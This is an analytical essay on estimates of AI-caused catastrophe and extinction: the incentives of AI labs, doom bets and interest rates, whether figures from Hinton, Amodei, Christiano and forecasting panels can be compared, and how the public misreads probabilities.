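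Suppose the head of a laboratory puts the risk of extinction at 15 percent. Whether to keep building depends on how closing the laboratory would change that risk. If closing would leave the field to less careful rivals and raise the risk to 16 percent, staying open saves more than 80 million lives in expectation. But closing might instead ease the competition between laboratories and lower the risk to 14 percent, in which case staying open loses as many lives. The estimate is 15 percent in both cases, so it doesn't show that the head of the laboratory is being inconsistent by continuing to build. At that level of risk, though, a mistake about the direction of the change would do enormous harm, and the person judging the direction stands to gain a great deal of money and influence by concluding that closing would raise the risk.

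Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought this reasoning into public view. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, and he left the industry altogether. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers who clearly see the dangers keep working because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also held that private companies should not be making this decision on their own.

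Competitors may well take over whatever work a laboratory stops doing. If they would replace all of it, stopping does no good, but it doesn't follow that continuing does any good. A researcher who makes no difference to the risk could just as well do something else. To justify building, a developer must also claim that their laboratory makes the outcome safer than its replacement would, or that it brings benefits nobody else would. Citing competitors as a reason to continue is also partly self-fulfilling, since each laboratory is one of the competitors that the others cite.

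Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and stayed at Anthropic. The case for working from inside is that someone trying to make powerful AI safe may need access to it, and Hubinger believes that Anthropic is trying its best. But he also said that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His presence lowers the risk only if his team's work reduces it by more than the team's reputation increases it by helping Anthropic attract staff and money to build stronger models.

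Coxon and Hubinger could both be right about their own jobs, because two people with the same estimate of the danger can have opposite duties. A pretraining researcher who leaves removes a small contribution to making models more capable, while an alignment researcher who leaves removes a small contribution to making them safe.

Stanciuc described the companies' position as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real and nobody thinks they can stop alone. That suggests a fairer test of the builders' sincerity: someone who continues only because others would overtake them should welcome rules that slow everyone down. On this test, Amodei and Musk do better than their critics might expect, at least in words. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, linked to a Channel 4 News report that Musk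 and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had backed Amodei's call to slow down AI. Häggström, however, read a paper of Amodei's from earlier in the year as an argument for acceleration. Supporting a particular rule that would cost one's own company money would also be much better evidence of sincerity than supporting a slowdown in general, which is easy to do.

Critics can avoid these calculations by arguing that it is wrong to help expose people to a deadly risk without their consent, even if someone else would do so anyway. Coxon's objection to private companies making the decision alone is similar. A developer who accepts that principle can't answer it with an estimate of how much safer their laboratory is than its rivals, and one who rejects it should say so. Either way, the dispute is about values, and changing the 25 percent to 5 would not resolve it.

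Someone who gives this estimate may also have personal obligations. Gowers admits that he avoided thinking about the subject for a while because he feared what he might have to do. He wondered whether, if he came to accept the estimate of 30 percent within five years, he could look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, gave up mathematical research for AI safety right after winning a Fields Medal, though he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Few people have skills that would make such a sacrifice worthwhile. For most people who accept Hinton's figure, it probably supports something more modest, such as voting for politicians who take the risk seriously or giving money to people who work on it.

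### Betting on the end of the world

People's investments may not show whether they believe their estimate any more clearly than their actions at work do. *Betting on AI risk* cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked why people who believe so strongly in AI doom don't act on the belief in the market. One common answer is that they did, by buying shares in Nvidia, and got rich. Those purchases show that they expected AI to be important, but an investor who thought AI was perfectly safe would have had the same reason to buy.

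An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be left to collect if the pessimist won. Bryan Caplan, an economist who finds the fear of AI fanciful, got round this by paying first. In January 2017, Caplan (2017) announced that he had sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would pay him back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human aims had ended the world before 1 January 2030. The full terms, reprinted in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, make disputes unlikely, because Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth at the deadline.

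If Yudkowsky values a dollar in 2030 as much as one in 2017, he can expect to profit from the bet only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above 50 percent. Someone who put it at 15 percent would expect to repay $170 for every $100 received, and should refuse. They should agree to repay at most about $118 if doom hasn't come by then. So refusing Caplan's terms doesn't suggest that someone with Hinton's estimate is insincere.

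Accepting the terms isn't strong evidence of belief either. The bet is effectively a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. If he could borrow elsewhere at 3 percent above inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and he would repay nothing under either arrangement if the world ended. So his probability of doom can't explain why he would choose the bet over such a loan. Caplan himself sees it mainly as a bet that interest rates, after subtracting inflation, will stay below 5.5 percent. Yudkowsky had another motive. He asked Caplan to tell readers that he strongly prefers the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's unbroken record of winning bets.

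In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 in 2026 to a second pessimist, Greg Colburn, who will owe him $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Because the bet runs for less than four years, Colburn is paying at least 19 percent a year. That is better evidence of sincere alarm than Yudkowsky's rate, though the sum is still small.

Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, which he thinks they would obviously do if they took their view seriously. He is wrong by a wide margin about someone who puts the risk at 15 percent over 30 years. That is a yearly risk of 0.54 percent, which makes them very slightly less likely to have to repay a loan and justifies paying only about half a percentage point more in interest than they would otherwise accept. They would still see an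 85 percent chance of being alive and in debt after 30 years.

Caplan's point has more force against someone who gives 30 percent within five years, for whom the same reasoning justifies about seven extra percentage points of interest. Even they might have good reasons to refuse the loan. They would have to spend the money before the catastrophe to enjoy it, and if they spent it all and turned out to be wrong, they would be ruined. If they think anything can be done about the danger, they would do better to spend borrowed money on preventing it than on holidays.

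### What interest rates can show

Caplan's argument applies to whole economies as well as to individuals. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, reason that people who expect to be dead have little reason to save. People who expect AI to make them very rich have little reason to save either, since they will have plenty later. With fewer people willing to lend, real interest rates should rise. In the simplest version of their model,

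r = ρ + g / σ,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. The term ρ is their impatience, which includes the chance that they will not be alive to spend the money. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year, which Chow and his co-authors take as the mark of transformative AI, gives 31 percent.

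Real rates have never been close to that. In an earlier version on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the markets are badly wrong about it. Rates have risen since, but not dramatically. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He takes this as evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon, but concedes that growth of 5 percent a year would be hard to detect in interest rates.

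Hinton's estimate would be even harder to detect in interest rates. In the formula, a 15 percent risk spread over 30 years raises ρ, and so the real rate, by about half a percentage point. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the natural real rate, the level that would prevail without temporary disturbances, have risen by about one point since 2020, a rise they can't explain. If economists can't explain a one-point change, they can't tell from the presence or absence of a half-point change whether lenders expect extinction. The argument from interest rates is a reasonable test of the view that doom is 30 percent likely within five years, because if lenders shared that view, five-year rates would rise by about seven points, which would be easy to see.

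A rise wouldn't show that investors expected catastrophe anyway. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that in a standard model "doom" and "bliss" have identical effects on bond prices, because a bond's payment is useless to an investor if everyone is dead or if the world is so rich that money no longer matters. In 2026 a Reuters columnist suggested that long-term bond markets might finally be adjusting to AI, but the columnist's reasons were productivity and the cost of the investment boom, neither of which implies a danger to humanity.

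*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors more worried about extinction or more hopeful of explosive growth. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. In a simple model, the average release would have had to lower either investors' yearly probability of doom or bliss, by about 0.1 percentage points, or the growth they expected. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations that involve neither. For example, AI might enrich people who save a lot and want safe bonds, or improve the government's finances and so make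 its debt safer. They can't tell which explanation is right.

Economists have also questioned the theory itself. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI may produce much better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy something much better in 2040, people have reason to save it, and interest rates could fall. Chow and his co-authors accept that new goods could have this effect, but say it would weaken only the link between rates and growth, since people don't save for goods they don't expect to live to buy. Uncertainty also complicates the theory, because people who fear that AI might make them poor will save more as a precaution.

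Even if markets did show that investors consider extinction very unlikely, that would be evidence that investors disagree with Hinton, and perhaps a reason for him to lower his estimate, but it would not show that he doesn't believe it. The savings and debts of someone who sincerely believes the risk is 10 to 20 percent over several decades should look much like anyone else's, so they reveal little about whether that person is sincere. It would be more revealing to ask which safety measures they support against their own interests.

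## When can two people's estimates be compared?

Two people's estimates can be compared only if they are for the same event, over the same period and on the same assumptions. Suppose one surgeon puts the risk of an operation at 2 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. The first may mean death in the operating theatre, while the second may mean any serious complication within a year if the patient goes on smoking. They may agree completely, and the patient can't tell from the two numbers alone.

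Estimates of AI risk have to match in two more ways to be comparable. They should report the same kind of view, either the person's own view, based on their own reasoning, or a pooled view, which also gives weight to other people's opinions. They should also answer similarly worded questions, because a change of wording can change the answer a lot. Few of the figures that journalists compare with Hinton's match it in all five respects, and the meaning of Hinton's own figure has changed several times.

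### Hinton's figure since 2023

When an interviewer asked Hinton in March 2023 for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he laughed and put it between "naught percent and 100 percent", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. He added only that it was not inconceivable. The same year he put the chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity at about 10 percent, and 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) recounts that he raised it a year later. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years.

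Hinton's number has barely changed since then, but the event it refers to has. In April 2025 he told CBS there was a 10 to 20 percent chance "that these things will take over", as quoted in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025), but he named no period. At the AI for Good conference that July, the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked whether he put the risk of "something catastrophic happening to humanity" at about 20 percent in the next 20 years, and he replied, "More or less, yes." A few sentences later, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the two men agreed that this meant a 20 percent chance that AI "devours all of us". In August 2026 a CNN host credited Hinton with a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "will wipe out humanity". In September Scribner described the estimate as one of societal collapse. In October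 it appeared in the Guardian as an estimate of extinction in the coming decades.

Interviewers and reporters chose much of this wording. On *Newsnight*, the presenter put Hubinger's figure of 10 percent within ten years to Hinton, who called it "not an unreasonable estimate". The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) then reported that Hinton had told the BBC the probability was over 10 percent, although it quotes him as saying only "a 10% chance".

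Takeover and extinction would be equally likely only if AI were exactly as likely to take over and leave some people alive as to cause extinction without taking over, for example by helping terrorists design a virus. It would be odd if Hinton believed in such a coincidence. He is probably using one rough range for a loosely defined disaster, which is good enough for a warning. But anyone comparing him with a forecaster who has defined the event should bear in mind that Hinton's 10 to 20 percent may be for takeover, the event he named on CBS.

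The time in which Hinton expects the danger to arrive has also been getting shorter. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that he said on *Newsnight* that he used to expect it in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. This change should have raised his estimate if he thinks the risk is spread evenly over the years. But he may think that nearly all of the danger comes when machines first become more capable than people. In that case, if he now expects that moment in 2035 instead of 2055, his figure for the next ten years should rise from almost nothing to nearly the whole 10 to 20 percent, while his figure for the next 30 years stays the same. He also told CNN that he had become a little less scared in the past year or so because of the idea that people might build AI systems that care more about humans than about themselves.

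### Own and pooled views

Hinton's public estimate of 10 to 20 percent is lower than the one he reaches by his own reasoning. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and a colleague, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is "more than 50 percent". He added that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower, and that 10 to 20 percent is plausible once he takes account of the opinions of everybody he knows.

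A simple weighted average shows how far he may have moved from his own view. Suppose that view is 55 percent and the people he knows average 5 percent. To arrive at 15 percent, he must give his own view a weight of one fifth and theirs four fifths. That is a lot of deference from a Nobel laureate on a question in his own field, though not obviously too much, since he calls any such number a guess. The result also depends on whom he knows. If the people he knows averaged 30 percent instead, the same weights would give 35 percent.

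People making a decision should normally use their pooled view, because others may have noticed something they missed. Someone who wants to know what different experts have concluded should ask each expert for their own view, because pooled views hide disagreement. For example, two researchers whose own views are 60 percent and 4 percent might talk it over and each move halfway towards the other's figure. A journalist who then asked them both would hear 32 percent twice and might well report that two experts had independently reached the same figure.

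When Hubinger says that in his view the risk is over 10 percent, it isn't clear whether to compare his number with the 10 to 20 percent Hinton gave publicly or with Hinton's own hunch of more than 50 percent. The answer depends on how much Hubinger has already allowed for colleagues who disagree with him. The gap between Hinton's two figures also complicates Huang's picture of a scientist pushing his own hunch, since Hinton's hunch was at least two and a half times the upper figure he was publicising.

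### Amodei's 25 percent

In 2023 Dario Amodei said on a podcast that there was perhaps a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He was counting people's misuse of AI as well as failures of the AI itself. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* restated his 2025 estimate as a 25 percent chance of "human extinction within the next few decades", and linked to the Axios article as its source.

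Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction. A permanent dictatorship that controlled everyone through AI would be a really, really bad outcome, and so would a war that killed a hundred million people. If outcomes short of extinction account for half of his 25 percent, his figure for extinction is 12.5 percent, which is near the bottom of Hinton's range rather than above it.

The institute contrasted the restated figure with experts' estimates of 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050 to show that forecasts of AI catastrophe "vary wildly". Those experts were estimating the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by each date. Amodei is almost certainly more worried than they are, but nobody can work out how much more from his number, because he didn't define the event he was estimating.

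### Estimates with a fixed event and date

The same institute reduced this kind of ambiguity in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. For about four months, 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers, made forecasts, exchanged arguments and earned rewards for persuading one another. The median AI specialist gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, compared with about 2 percent for the median superforecaster. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and about 0.4 percent.

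Those numbers predate ChatGPT and are now mainly useful as history, but they show how much an estimate depends on the event in question. The specialists' estimate fell from 12 percent to 3 percent when the question changed from the death of a tenth of humanity to the death of nearly everyone. Quoting the 12 percent in support of Hinton's estimate of extinction would overstate their estimate of that risk fourfold.

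The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people for new forecasts at regular intervals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as coming from industry, academia and policy. The panel's ninth wave (19 May to 10 June 2026) covered catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the event much as the tournament did, as AI directly causing the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts also gave forecasts assuming slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and assuming rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

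Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) puts almost the same question to four leading AI models from different families and takes the median of their answers. It reports that each model searches the web, reads what it finds and gives a short rationale with its probabilities. The table compares AIRO's forecasts of 10 September 2026 with the median answers of LEAP's experts.

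| Chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The estimates behind AIRO's median vary widely. For 2050, Claude Opus 5's estimate was 1.5 percent, lower than the median human expert's, and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5 percent. The institute repeats the exercise weekly, which may be why Harford reported under 5 percent for 2050.

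Readers can easily take the wrong number from such a study. In AIRO's models, the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics, is 19 percent. That falls within Hinton's range, but more than a third of it comes from causes unrelated to AI.

Headlines about AI catastrophe also cover much smaller disasters. LEAP's experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They gave a 2 percent chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by then. A newspaper could make these experts sound far more frightened than Hinton by quoting the first figure, or far calmer by quoting the second.

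*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 percent chance of causing such an outcome within five years. These results are especially easy to confuse with Hubinger's estimate, though they cover half as many years and treat each kind of risk separately. A million deaths would be a terrible disaster, but they would amount to about one eight-thousandth of the world's population.

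### How the question changes the answer

Even a well-defined event gets different probabilities when researchers ask about it in different ways. Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts, tested several wordings. Asking about losing control of AI doubled the median answer from 5 percent to 10 percent. Another group of respondents, asked only about the next 100 years, gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent.

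The lowest mean, 9 percent, came from a question in a different form. Researchers had to assume that AI would one day do everything better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100 percent among five long-run results, from extremely good to extremely bad. The 9 percent was for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. It should have been at least as high as the 16.2 percent that others gave when asked directly about extinction or loss of power with no time limit, because "extremely bad" is, if anything, a wider category, and the researchers were already assuming the technology that makes such a result possible. Perhaps people think harder about the good outcomes when they have to give those a number too.

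The choice of average matters nearly as much as the wording. Hinton's estimate of 15 percent is close to the survey's mean of 14.4 or 16.2 but three times its median of 5, so someone could quote the survey correctly and call his estimate either typical or high. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, so the median is a better guide to what an ordinary researcher thinks. A third way to report such results is to count the people above some threshold. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 48 percent of 738 researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, which means that slightly more than half gave it less than 10.

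The persuasion tournament's organisers found a much larger effect when they asked some members of the public to give the risk of extinction as a percentage and others to complete the phrase "1 in X". Typical answers in the "1 in X" format were lower by several orders of magnitude. People answering in percentages seem to choose small whole numbers such as 1 or 5 even if they only mean "very unlikely", whereas in the "1 in X" format, 1 in 10 million is as easy to write as 1 in 10.

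An effect that large suggests that many people have no settled probability of extinction for a survey to measure. It probably matters less for Hinton, who has thought about the subject for years and whose 15 percent is easy to write as about 1 in 7. But it is a good reason not to compare an opinion poll's percentage with an expert's estimate, and not to treat a public median of a few percent as evidence that ordinary people see a serious danger.

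Some percentage estimates aren't probabilities. LEAP once asked its panel what share of panellists would later say that AI progress had matched a particular scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenario. It corrected the mistake after a reader pointed it out, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who is certain that 30 percent of the panel will call progress rapid should answer "30 percent", even though they are also certain that most of the panel won't.

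### One person with several numbers

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, published several estimates in 2023 that differ without contradicting each other, because each is for a different outcome. He gave a 22 percent probability to an AI takeover, 20 percent to most humans dying within ten years of the building of powerful AI (AI that makes human labour obsolete), and 46 percent to humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years.

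These estimates are consistent because the events overlap without being the same. AI might take over and leave most people alive, or most people might die in a war fought with new weapons while humans are still in charge. If every takeover and every mass death counts towards the 46 percent, together they account for 22 to 42 points of it. The remaining 4 to 24 points must come from futures that go permanently wrong in some other way, such as a worldwide tyranny run by people.

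A journalist who wants Christiano's p(doom) can therefore choose between 20, 22 and 46 percent, and some published lists give 50. Depending on the choice, Christiano seems either to nearly agree with Hinton's 10 to 20 percent or to seriously dispute it. Two of Christiano's figures also cover a period that starts when somebody builds powerful AI, whereas Hinton's period starts when he is speaking. If Christiano thought there was a 70 percent chance of powerful AI by 2040, his 20 percent for mass death would contribute only 14 percentage points to an estimate for 2050.

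His recent statements depend on yet another condition. In September 2026 he wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that we will permanently lose control of it. Expecting something means thinking it more likely than not, so this puts the conditional probability above 50 percent, well above the 22 percent he gave takeover in 2023. The two estimates are compatible, because superintelligence might not come, or might come only after alignment has improved. But he has become more worried about timing. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", though he put no number on that risk.

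*If Anyone Builds It* objects to single p(doom) figures partly because they hide conditions like this one. Two people may give the same high number, one because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe and the other because they think it can but won't. They would still disagree about almost everything a government needs to know. The supplement proposes giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society.

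The survey of 272 experts did roughly that (University of Queensland, 2026). The estimated chance of catastrophe within five years was above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks if nobody acts to reduce them, but for only five if governments and companies adopt pragmatic measures. An expert who expects those measures could give a much lower estimate than one who doesn't, even if they agree about the technology. Hinton similarly says that a takeover is more likely if companies keep putting profit first, but he gives only one range for all the ways that governments and companies might behave.

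### Which gaps are real disagreements

Hinton and Hubinger don't clearly disagree. Hinton told *Newsnight* that the danger may come within ten years, and he accepted 10 percent, Hubinger's lower bound, as reasonable for that period. The two would differ if Hinton spread his 15 percent evenly over 30 years, which would leave only about 5 percent for the next ten, but he doesn't seem to do so. There is no evidence of a dispute between Hinton and Amodei either, since two people who agree would give a higher number to a broader event.

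The gap between Hinton and LEAP's experts is harder to explain away. The experts gave a 2 percent chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, while Hinton gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction in the coming decades. The gap would be larger if both estimates were for extinction, which the experts must consider less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. It would also be larger if we used Hinton's own estimate, which is higher than his pooled one. Extending the experts' period to 2100 raises their estimate only to 5 percent.

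They might disagree with him only about how soon very capable AI will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median LEAP expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do nearly all non-physical work) exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, which implies a chance of about 40 percent by then. If all of the 2 percent risk comes from such systems, the risk given that they arrive by 2050 is 2 divided by 40, or 5 percent.

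Medians from separate questions don't have to combine this neatly, but the experts' answers for rapid progress also give 5 percent by 2050. Experts who came to share Hinton's expectations about speed would therefore still put the risk at about a third of the middle of his range. The remaining disagreement is about how dangerous such systems would be, unless most of Hinton's 10 to 20 percent consists of takeovers that kill relatively few people, which an interviewer could settle by asking him.

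The persuasion tournament gives the best evidence that some of these disagreements are real. Its specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions about AI, with the same definitions and deadline, and had months to discover any misunderstandings. Their estimates still differed about sixfold on catastrophe and eightfold on extinction, and the arguments barely changed them.

Huang's disagreement with Hinton can't be measured, because Huang rejected Hinton's figure without offering his own. He might put the risk at 2 percent by 2050, like the median LEAP expert, or at one in a million. By the reasoning about precautions, someone who estimates 2 percent would have to support much of what Hinton is asking for.

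## How do listeners understand a 10 to 20 percent risk?

A listener who knows exactly which event and period an estimate covers can still misunderstand it. Huang treated Hinton's figure as one more prediction of disaster, and someone who subtracts it from 100 can take it as an assurance that we will survive. Psychologists have studied such misreadings for decades, mostly with forecasts of rain, floods and elections. Many of those forecasts gave chances of 10 to 30 percent, which is close to the 10 to 20 percent range. But the worst outcome was usually getting wet, losing an election or having a house flooded, so applying the results to human extinction takes some care.

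### Turning a percentage into a yes or no

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what the forecast in the title means. People could answer that it will rain on 30 percent of days like tomorrow, for 30 percent of the time tomorrow, or in 30 percent of the region. Meteorologists mean the first. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. In all four European cities, the most common answer was 30 percent of the time.

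People who chose the share of time or of the region took rain as certain, and were unsure only how long it would last or where it would fall. A few people thought three in ten meteorologists expected rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac gave them a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their sexual encounters.

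"A 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone" can be misread in similar ways, to mean that AI will kill a tenth of humanity or that a tenth of experts expect it to kill everyone. The first mistake is especially easy because forecasters also ask about the death of a tenth of humanity. The rain survey used a 30 percent chance, which is higher than Hinton's estimate, and a trivial harm. But people misunderstood what the percentage was a percentage of, and there is no obvious reason why higher stakes would correct that.

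Survey respondents also said how likely rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was between 51 and 56 percent, depending on how they had understood the forecast. A threshold of about 50 percent makes sense if carrying an umbrella is half as bad as getting wet. Someone who applied the same threshold to extinction would ignore any risk in Hinton's range.

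*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) uses the term "deterministic construal error" for reading an uncertain forecast as a definite one. Joslyn and Savelli had shown people a forecast temperature with a bracket around it, and a key explaining that the true temperature had an 80 percent chance of falling inside the bracket. Of these people, 36 percent mistook the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. Drawing the bracket with broken lines or blurred ends didn't help. When Joslyn and Savelli gave the same information as text, 94 percent of people identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

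That is mildly reassuring about Hinton's figure, which usually reaches the public as text or speech. Joslyn and Savelli also review experiments in which people given numerical probabilities made better decisions than people given a single definite forecast, whatever their education. But most of this work concerned everyday weather, and people who can use a 40 percent chance of frost may not be able to use a 15 percent chance of extinction.

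Joslyn and Savelli think people make the error because one outcome is easier to keep in mind than several, and because most decisions are between acting and not acting. Journalists add to the problem. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that the press turns forecasters' percentages into "it will rain or it will not rain".

People can make the same simplification after the event. *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More* (Brogan, 2022) describes a fallacy, identified by Philip Tetlock, of judging a forecast only by which side of 50 percent it was on. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, people who commit this fallacy call the forecast right when it rains and wrong when it doesn't. If it rained on 15 of the 100 days to which a forecaster had given a 15 percent chance, they would count 15 mistakes, even though the forecasts were perfectly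 calibrated.

### What people made of the 2016 election

The best-known case of the fallacy followed the 2016 American presidential election. FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's forecasting site, had given Donald Trump a 29 percent chance of winning (Votamatic, 2016). When he won, Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016) declared that only Trump himself, not Silver, had forecast the result correctly.

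FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance of winning in 2016, and events with that probability happen more than one time in four. Some other forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chances as high as 99 percent. Trump's victory was 29 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under a 99 percent forecast for Clinton, yet people who look only at which candidate each forecast favored will consider both equally wrong.

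Votamatic made a better criticism, which was that FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a higher chance because it trusted the polls less, not because it found more support for him in them. That distrust pulled its estimate towards 50 percent. Its best guess, like every other forecast based on polls, was that Clinton would win a particular set of states worth 323 electoral votes. That guess was wrong, but it would be unfair to conclude that the 29 percent was wrong too, since doubting the polls was sensible and the number reflected that doubt.

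Clinton later said that nobody would ever know how many people had thought the election was "in the bag" after hearing that she had an 88 percent chance of winning. That left a 12 percent chance of losing, which is within Hinton's range. Many of her supporters apparently found that risk negligible, although the same risk of extinction sounds alarming.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested how people read such numbers. They gave 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the preferred candidate's expected vote share, which varied from 45 to 55 percent. Others saw the matching probability of victory, which varied from 13 to 87 percent, and others saw both.

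At the top of the scale, people who read that the candidate would get 55 percent of the vote expected 56.5 percent. People who read that the candidate had an 87 percent chance of winning, the same forecast expressed as a probability, expected 64.6 percent of the vote, a landslide. Roughly one in ten of those who saw only the chance of winning reported that number as the candidate's share of the vote.

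The same people also underestimated the candidate's chance of winning, putting it at 70 percent on average after reading a forecast of 87 percent. In every version of the experiment, answers were much closer to 50 percent than the forecasts were, which suggests that listeners may hear a stated 13 percent as something higher. Confusion with vote shares explains part of this, since 38 percent of participants gave the same number for vote share and chance of winning. Some may also have distrusted forecasters after 2016. Neither explanation applies directly to AI, so listeners may not inflate Hinton's number by the same amount.

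Westwood and colleagues then ran a game in which 1,171 people could pay a dollar to vote for their team, winning two dollars if it won and losing two if it lost. Turnout was about 3.4 percentage points lower when a team had a 70 percent chance of winning than when the contest was even, and 6.9 points lower at 90 percent. The researchers found no sign that likely winners and likely losers behaved differently. Most players remembered the probabilities correctly, so they abstained because of what the numbers implied about their vote, not because they had misread them.

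These experiments used probabilities similar to Hinton's, but the stakes were a few dollars or an imaginary Senate seat. The game shows how even an accurate estimate could discourage action. Someone who hears that humanity has an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe may relax, and someone who hears that the risk is 15 percent may despair, if they conclude that nothing they do will matter. Whether they are right depends on how much people can reduce the risk, not on the estimate.

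### Towards the event or away from it

A listener who commits the fallacy hears Hinton's 15 percent as a "no", because 15 is less than 50, but Huang heard it as a "yes". Research on what psychologists call directionality may explain why. Two phrases can express the same probability, yet one can draw attention to the possibility that an event will happen and the other to the possibility that it won't.

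*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 301 British residents gave a numerical probability for a phrase, then finished a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…". They could choose a reason for flooding ("It is close to the river") or a reason against it ("It is far from the river"). The table gives the average results for four phrases.

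| Phrase | Probability people thought it meant | Chose a reason against the flood |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 19% | 91% |
| "The likelihood is low" | 18% | 86% |
| "There is a small probability" | 15% | 43% |
| "There is a small possibility" | 15% | 21% |

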